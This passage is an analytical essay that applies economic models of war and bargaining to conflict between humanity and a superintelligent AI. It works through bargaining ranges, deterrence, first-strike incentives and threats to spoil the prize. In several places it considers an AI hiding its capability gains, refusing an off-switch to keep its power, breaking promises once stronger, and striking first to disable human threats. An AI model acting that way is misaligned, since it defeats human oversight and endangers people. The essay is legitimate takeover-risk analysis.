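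Leeson's evidence about slaves is the most relevant to a superintelligence. Withholding works for goods that don't exist until somebody makes or gathers them. Land, sunlight and metal ore already exist, so people can't withhold them by not producing them. If the AI needs people to mine Thompson's zinc, they can withhold it by leaving it in the ground, much as they could leave rubber ungathered. An AI with its own mining machines can start mining the zinc as soon as it arrives.

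### An AI with no interest in human property

Thompson also considers an AI that is indifferent to the resources humans hold, perhaps because it is self-sufficient. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though its projects might do great harm as a side effect. People could then pay it to stop. This idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that the victim of a harm such as pollution can bargain with whoever causes it, if the bargain is easy enough to make and enforce. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

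But the AI has to want the payment. Suppose its factories will do 1,000 units of damage to people, and moving the factories would cost the AI 300. People would gladly pay 300, or even 900. But if everything they own is worth only 5 to the AI, they can't cover the cost of the move, however desperate they are. The AI would also have to keep its word when nobody could punish it for breaking it.

An AI that doesn't need people's work could still want their land for its factories, but Thompson treats such an AI as though it also wouldn't want what people own. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence would go on to use all the sunlight, rather than every one of them stopping at a few gigawatts. An AI that stopped there could leave people alone without any payment, but one that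 kept expanding would have a strong reason to take their land and none to tax their work. None of Thompson's four games covers this second case.

### Three conditions, and replaceability

Thompson concludes that three things must all be true for the worst outcome to occur:

- Humans cannot credibly punish the AI.
- They have no way to leave.
- The AI is short-sighted.

The worst outcome, as he defines it, is that the AI takes everything people have. Nobody dies in the model, but people are left poorer and less productive, and the AI takes what they make each year.

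The worst outcome requires that humans cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the AI is either short-sighted or able to replace their work cheaply. As the table of discount rates shows, an AI that can replace people cheaply may steal everything even if it is extremely patient. Replaceability is therefore an alternative to short-sightedness rather than a fourth condition, so it does not make the worst outcome less likely than Thompson thinks.

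Replaceability also weakens the second protection. A rival AI welcomes refugees because it can tax what they produce. If it has cheaper machines of its own, it has no reason to compete for them as jurisdictions compete for residents in Tiebout's model. Only the threat of punishment still works when the AI has no use for human labour, because that threat depends on humans' ability to harm the AI.

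## Bargaining, deterrence and threats to spoil the prize

In Thompson's first game, humans can only punish a theft or let it pass. They might get more from a threat by negotiating before anyone attacks. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to negotiate a settlement, even though war wastes resources whoever wins. His answer has become a standard model of war, and we can use it to calculate how much a far weaker side could demand.

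### Why some deal is better than fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the AI wins the whole prize with probability p, and humans win it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs the AI cA and humans cH, both measured as shares of the prize. The AI can therefore expect p − cA from war, and humans can expect 1 − p − cH. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives the AI a share between

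p − cA and p + cH

If the AI's chance of winning a war (p) is 0.7, and fighting loses the AI 0.1 of the prize's value (cA) and humans 0.2 (cH), the AI can expect 0.6 from war and humans can expect 0.1. Fighting uses up the remaining 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.9 of the prize therefore leaves both sides better off than war. These deals make up the bargaining range.

The cost cA includes what the AI spends on fighting and the part of the prize that the fighting destroys. In the first example of the earlier decision rule, the AI attacked because it expected 43 from attacking and only 30 from trade. Humans could have prevented that war by giving the AI a little more than 13 on top of the trade.

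Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. He thinks this is usually realistic, because governments can add money or other concessions to a deal. The United States, for example, paid for Louisiana and Alaska. Lotteries can also divide a prize, and Mafia bosses have used them to share out construction contracts.

The two sides could settle on any deal in the range, depending on how they bargain. In Fearon's simplest game, one side makes a final demand and the other accepts it or fights. If the AI makes the demand, it takes 0.9 of the prize and leaves humans 0.1, just enough to stop them from fighting. If humans make the demand, they keep 0.4.

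### When the AI is almost certain to win

Now suppose that p is 0.999 and cA is 0.0001. The AI can expect 0.9989 from war, so a deal is still possible, but humans can get at most 0.11% of the prize. Of that share, 0.1 percentage points come from their one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and only 0.01 from the AI's wish to avoid the cost of fighting.

A peaceful bargain may leave humans with nothing. If war would cost humans more than 0.1% of the prize, p + cH is greater than 1. Nobody can take more than the whole prize, so the range of bargains stops at 1, and humans would do better to hand over everything than to fight. The model predicts that a peaceful bargain exists, but it counts total surrender as a bargain.

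Whether people could live on 0.11% of the prize depends on what the prize is. If it were all the land on Earth, they would keep about 160,000 square kilometres. Eight billion people would have to live there nearly 40 times as densely as people do in Bangladesh, with no room for farms. If the prize were the Sun's entire output, 0.11% would be about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

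A share too small to live on also breaks Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Suppose people need 1% of the prize to survive. A guaranteed 0.11% is worth nothing to them, so they would rather fight for a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping everything. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal both sides prefer to war exists even when they like to gamble, because fighting still wastes resources. For example, they could draw lots at the same odds as the war. But a superintelligence that lost the draw could take the prize anyway.

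### How the two sides could misjudge each other

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, we need to explain why wars happen. Fearon gives two main explanations. Each side may have private information that it has reason to hide or misrepresent, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, published in *AI & Society* in July 2025, applies both explanations to humans and AGI.

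Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose war would again cost the AI 0.1 and humans 0.2. The AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, but humans think the AI's chance is only 30%. The AI then insists on at least 0.6 of the prize and humans insist on at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate of it by more than the combined cost of the war, which is 0.3 here.

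Goldstein gives many reasons why humans and AIs would find it hard to estimate their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody can work out an AI's chances from its score on a multiple-choice test. The two sides have never fought before, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, might not harm an AI. Researchers also can't see how an AI would try to solve a problem, and its behaviour may change in unfamiliar situations. He adds that the two sides might fight more over data and control of the internet than over territory, and that there are few past conflicts of that kind from which to judge the odds.

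But uncertainty alone does not cause war, since both sides might be equally unsure and estimate similar odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who regard AIs as permanently obedient tools may be certain that humans would win. Each side might also bluff.

The two sides could remedy this by telling each other what they know, but that can be difficult even for governments. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its army could fight. Russia would not have believed boasts, and Japan could not explain its plans without giving Russia a chance to prepare. An AI that had discovered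 a flaw in human computer systems would face the same problem, because revealing the flaw to prove its strength would allow humans to repair it.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds but the AI doesn't know how much humans would lose by fighting. Suppose the AI's chance of winning, p, is 0.7, and it thinks the humans' loss, cH, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.3 of the prize. It can safely demand 0.7 of the prize, or demand more and risk a refusal. The table shows its best demand in Fearon's model.

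| AI's cost of fighting (cA) | AI's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 in 3 |
| Almost 0 | 0.85 | 1 in 2 |

The AI demands more when it has less to lose from war, and humans are then more likely to refuse. Having little to lose can therefore lead to war even if the AI would rather have a deal.

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into how AI systems work. Both would help if the risk of conflict came from disagreement about each side's strength. But Powell argues that better information can also make war more likely. In 1938, British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted and hoped that limited concessions would satisfy him. They became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of his aims. Humans who learned what a hostile AI wanted might likewise conclude that no deal with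 it would last.

### When one side is gaining strength

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose an AI now has a 30% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 20% of the prize. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize. If they wait until the AI's chance is 90%, the AI will insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving them no more than 0.28. The AI could promise to accept a smaller share later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

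Powell derives a simple condition for this kind of war. If both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. When d is 0.2, humans attack if they expect the AI's chance to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the prize, no increase would be large enough. As Fearon points out, the declining side need not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

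Goldstein expects AI to cause unusually large shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power, but they may also acquire some abilities suddenly. AIs that help to design better AIs could speed up this improvement. An AI that expected humans to attack before it grew stronger might strike first or try to hide its progress. Hiding it would make it even harder for the two sides to agree on each side's chances of winning.

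Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow. In the example, humans would have no reason to attack if they could keep the AI's chance of winning below 55%. The AI might welcome a limit, since Fearon notes that a rising power can avoid being attacked by giving up some of its new strength. But each side would need a way to check that the other kept to the limit.

Some bargains would change who was stronger. If an AI let humans install an off-switch, it would lose much of its power to resist whatever they demanded next. Humans would run the same risk if they let the AI improve itself. Fearon's historical example is the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more.

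Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise over self-improvement, but Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which small concessions prevent war. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side never has a good moment to fight. Computing power is easier to concede in small amounts than an off-switch that either works or doesn't. Humans might avoid war by handing over computing power gradually, yet end up with almost nothing.

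*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes "Ethelred's trap", named after an English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. If payments make the other side a bigger threat, a government may prefer to fight at once.

### The advantage of attacking first

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning if it attacks first, but only a 50% chance if humans do. With the same costs as before, the AI will attack unless it gets at least 0.8 of the prize, and humans will attack unless they get at least 0.3. These shares add up to more than the whole prize. Both sides could still prefer some deal to war, but at least one would gain by breaking it. In Fearon's model, this happens when the advantage of attacking first exceeds the combined cost of war.

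Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that the incentive to attack first has often been strong enough to cause a war between states by itself. European leaders believed in 1914 that attacking first gave a great advantage, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks this incentive more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

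Fear can make a smaller advantage dangerous. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, most players want peace, but each thinks there is a small chance that the other will attack whatever happens. The players who would lose least by attacking do so as a precaution. This gives slightly more reluctant players a reason to attack as well, and the fear can spread until everyone attacks. Humans who could not tell hostile AIs from harmless ones would be in a similar position, as would harmless AIs that expected humans to shut them all down.

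### Agreeing on limits

A war might not kill everyone if both sides respected some limits. Goldstein gives an example in which each side receives 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, to explain how enemies reach this understanding. Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are limits so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them, such as a shoreline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that few such limits would make sense to both humans and AIs. An AI may have no civilians to protect in return for sparing human ones, and its computers may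 be inside human cities.

He suggests creating the missing similarities. Humans could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a cluster of computers. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists in 1955.

This part of Goldstein's argument seems weaker than the part about shifting power. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble coordinating if that were their only problem, since they could talk. Humans and AIs could talk too. They would have more trouble if they disagreed about whether the war should have limits at all, or if one side had nothing to fear from a total war.

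### What changes for a superintelligence

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the costs of conflict fall as one side becomes much stronger. Fearon's formula still gives an answer in that case, but the causes of war that Goldstein describes would no longer work in the same way.

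A superintelligence would probably estimate its chances well, but humans might not. If they wrongly thought they had a 30% chance of winning and that war would set them back by the equivalent of 20% of the prize, they would insist on 10% of the prize from an AI that would concede at most 0.11%. The AI might then have to demonstrate its strength. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight to do this because their enemies don't believe what they say.

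In this model, if humans did understand the odds, they would be more likely to surrender to a superintelligence than to fight it. Suppose again that the AI thinks cH is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.3, but now p is 0.999 and cA is 0.0001. The AI's best demand is the entire prize, and humans have only about a one-in-300 chance of refusing it.

Humans would also have little reason to fight to prevent a further shift in power, because an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning can gain only another tenth of a percentage point. They would be most tempted to attack earlier, when they still have a good chance of winning and expect to lose that chance. Attacking first would matter only while humans could still do the AI serious damage by surprise.

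But the problem of broken promises would get worse. A superintelligence that agreed to leave humans 0.11% of the prize would have a reason to keep its word only as long as humans could resist. If they gave up their weapons or it became stronger, it could demand a new deal. It would also have no reason to limit a war in return for human restraint, because humans could do it little harm by fighting without limits.

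### What a threat to spoil the prize is worth

Humans can hold out for at most (1 − p) + cA. They can raise this limit by improving their chance of winning or by increasing cA, the AI's losses from war. If they doubled their chance of winning from 0.1% to 0.2%, they could hold out for another 0.1% of the prize. If they could credibly threaten to destroy 5% of what the AI wanted, cA would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0501, and they could hold out for about 5.1%. A side with almost no chance of winning therefore gains far more from a credible threat to spoil the prize than from slightly improving its chance of winning.

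The AI would discount the threat if it doubted that humans would or could carry it out.

| Share of the prize humans threaten to destroy | Chance that they succeed, in the AI's estimate | Most they could hold out for |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.11% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.61% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.61% |

These are upper limits. If the AI makes the final demand, it offers humans only what they would get by fighting, 1 − p − cH, which does not depend on cA. To get better terms, humans would have to commit to rejecting a bad offer before the AI made it. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's comparison with haggling, in which the first person to make a firm offer wins. If two people haggle by letter, both may commit before either hears from the other, and then there is no sale. An AI that decided much faster than governments could agree on a position would usually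 commit first.

Accepting even a reasonable offer from the AI might be risky for humans. Fearon argues in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that accepting an offer can reveal that one would accept a worse one. If humans accepted 5% of the prize and the AI could then revise its offer, it might soon offer them only 3%.

A threat can still prevent a war, even if it doesn't improve the terms of peace, because it makes war less attractive to the AI. For example, the threat could outweigh a small advantage from attacking first.

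### Would humans carry out the threat?

Humans could threaten to make power stations, computer chips or land useless to an AI that wanted them. But people depend on some of these more than an AI does. Hospitals and water systems would fail without electricity, and people would starve if they contaminated their farmland, while an AI could still put solar panels on it. Chips are a more promising target because people can live without them, though a modern economy would suffer badly.

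An AI might be harder to deter if people believed it would spare them than if they expected it to kill everyone. People who expected to die anyway would have nothing to lose by carrying out even a ruinous threat. If the AI offered to spare the survivors and they believed it, they would have something to lose again and might hesitate. They might even give up the threat, though it was their only means of holding the AI to its offer.

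Among humans, a weak group may fight a hopeless war to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens as examples. This reason would not apply to humanity's last stand against a single superintelligence, since there would be no later attacker to discourage.

People could also make the threat take effect automatically, so that their reluctance to carry it out no longer mattered, but a false alarm might then set it off. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a faulty early-warning system could lead a country to launch its missiles in the mistaken belief that war had started. A false alarm in a system designed to wreck the power supply would do severe harm to the people who built it.

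### Could the AI disarm them first?

A superintelligence would try to disable the threat before it attacked. Humans would then face the same dilemma as Japan in 1904. The AI would not believe in a threat it knew nothing about, but the more humans revealed, the easier the threat would be to disable. If the AI had a 99% chance of disabling a threat to spoil 5% of the prize, the largest share humans could hold out for would fall from 5.1% to 0.16%.

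If the AI can disable a threat only by surprise, it has a reason to attack first. It will lose 5.01% of the prize in a war if it waits until humans are ready to respond, but only 0.01% if it strikes first and succeeds. A threat that could survive a surprise attack would not create this incentive.

The AI would also have a reason to attack while humans were still preparing the threat, because it could expect 99.89% of the prize by attacking at once but might have to settle for as little as 94.9% if it waited. This is the problem of shifting power in reverse, since the AI is the side whose bargaining position is weakening. Humans would therefore need to have the threat in place before the AI was strong enough to stop them.

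Humans may not be able to threaten 5% of what a superintelligence wants. If it wants the energy of distant galaxies, they could do little more than damage its machines on Earth and delay it. By Ord's estimate, a ten-year delay would lose it about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe. That is still about 120 times what it would lose from a one-month delay to keep Earth liveable, so a patient AI would do better to spare people who could credibly threaten the longer delay and posed no other danger. But the threat would no longer work once the AI had enough industry beyond human reach, and the AI could then gain a little by taking Earth as well.

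### The expense of living under a threat

An AI that humans can threaten has to keep guarding against them. In most models of war, being ready to fight costs nothing, but Powell shows that when it is expensive, a side may attack to escape the expense. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to dictatorship or to war. Eisenhower wondered whether the country might have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

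In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient and neither gains by attacking first, at least one prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they must permanently spend on defence. Suppose war would destroy 5%. If the AI spent 4% of all resources each year guarding against humans and humans spent 3% guarding against the AI, defence would use up 7% and at least one side would attack. If each spent 1%, neither would have this reason to fight.

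A new human weapon can therefore make war more likely if it forces the AI to devote more resources to protection than the weapon adds to the losses from war. This is most likely while the AI is still small, because an AI that controlled the Sun's output would need only a tiny share of its resources to guard against humans.
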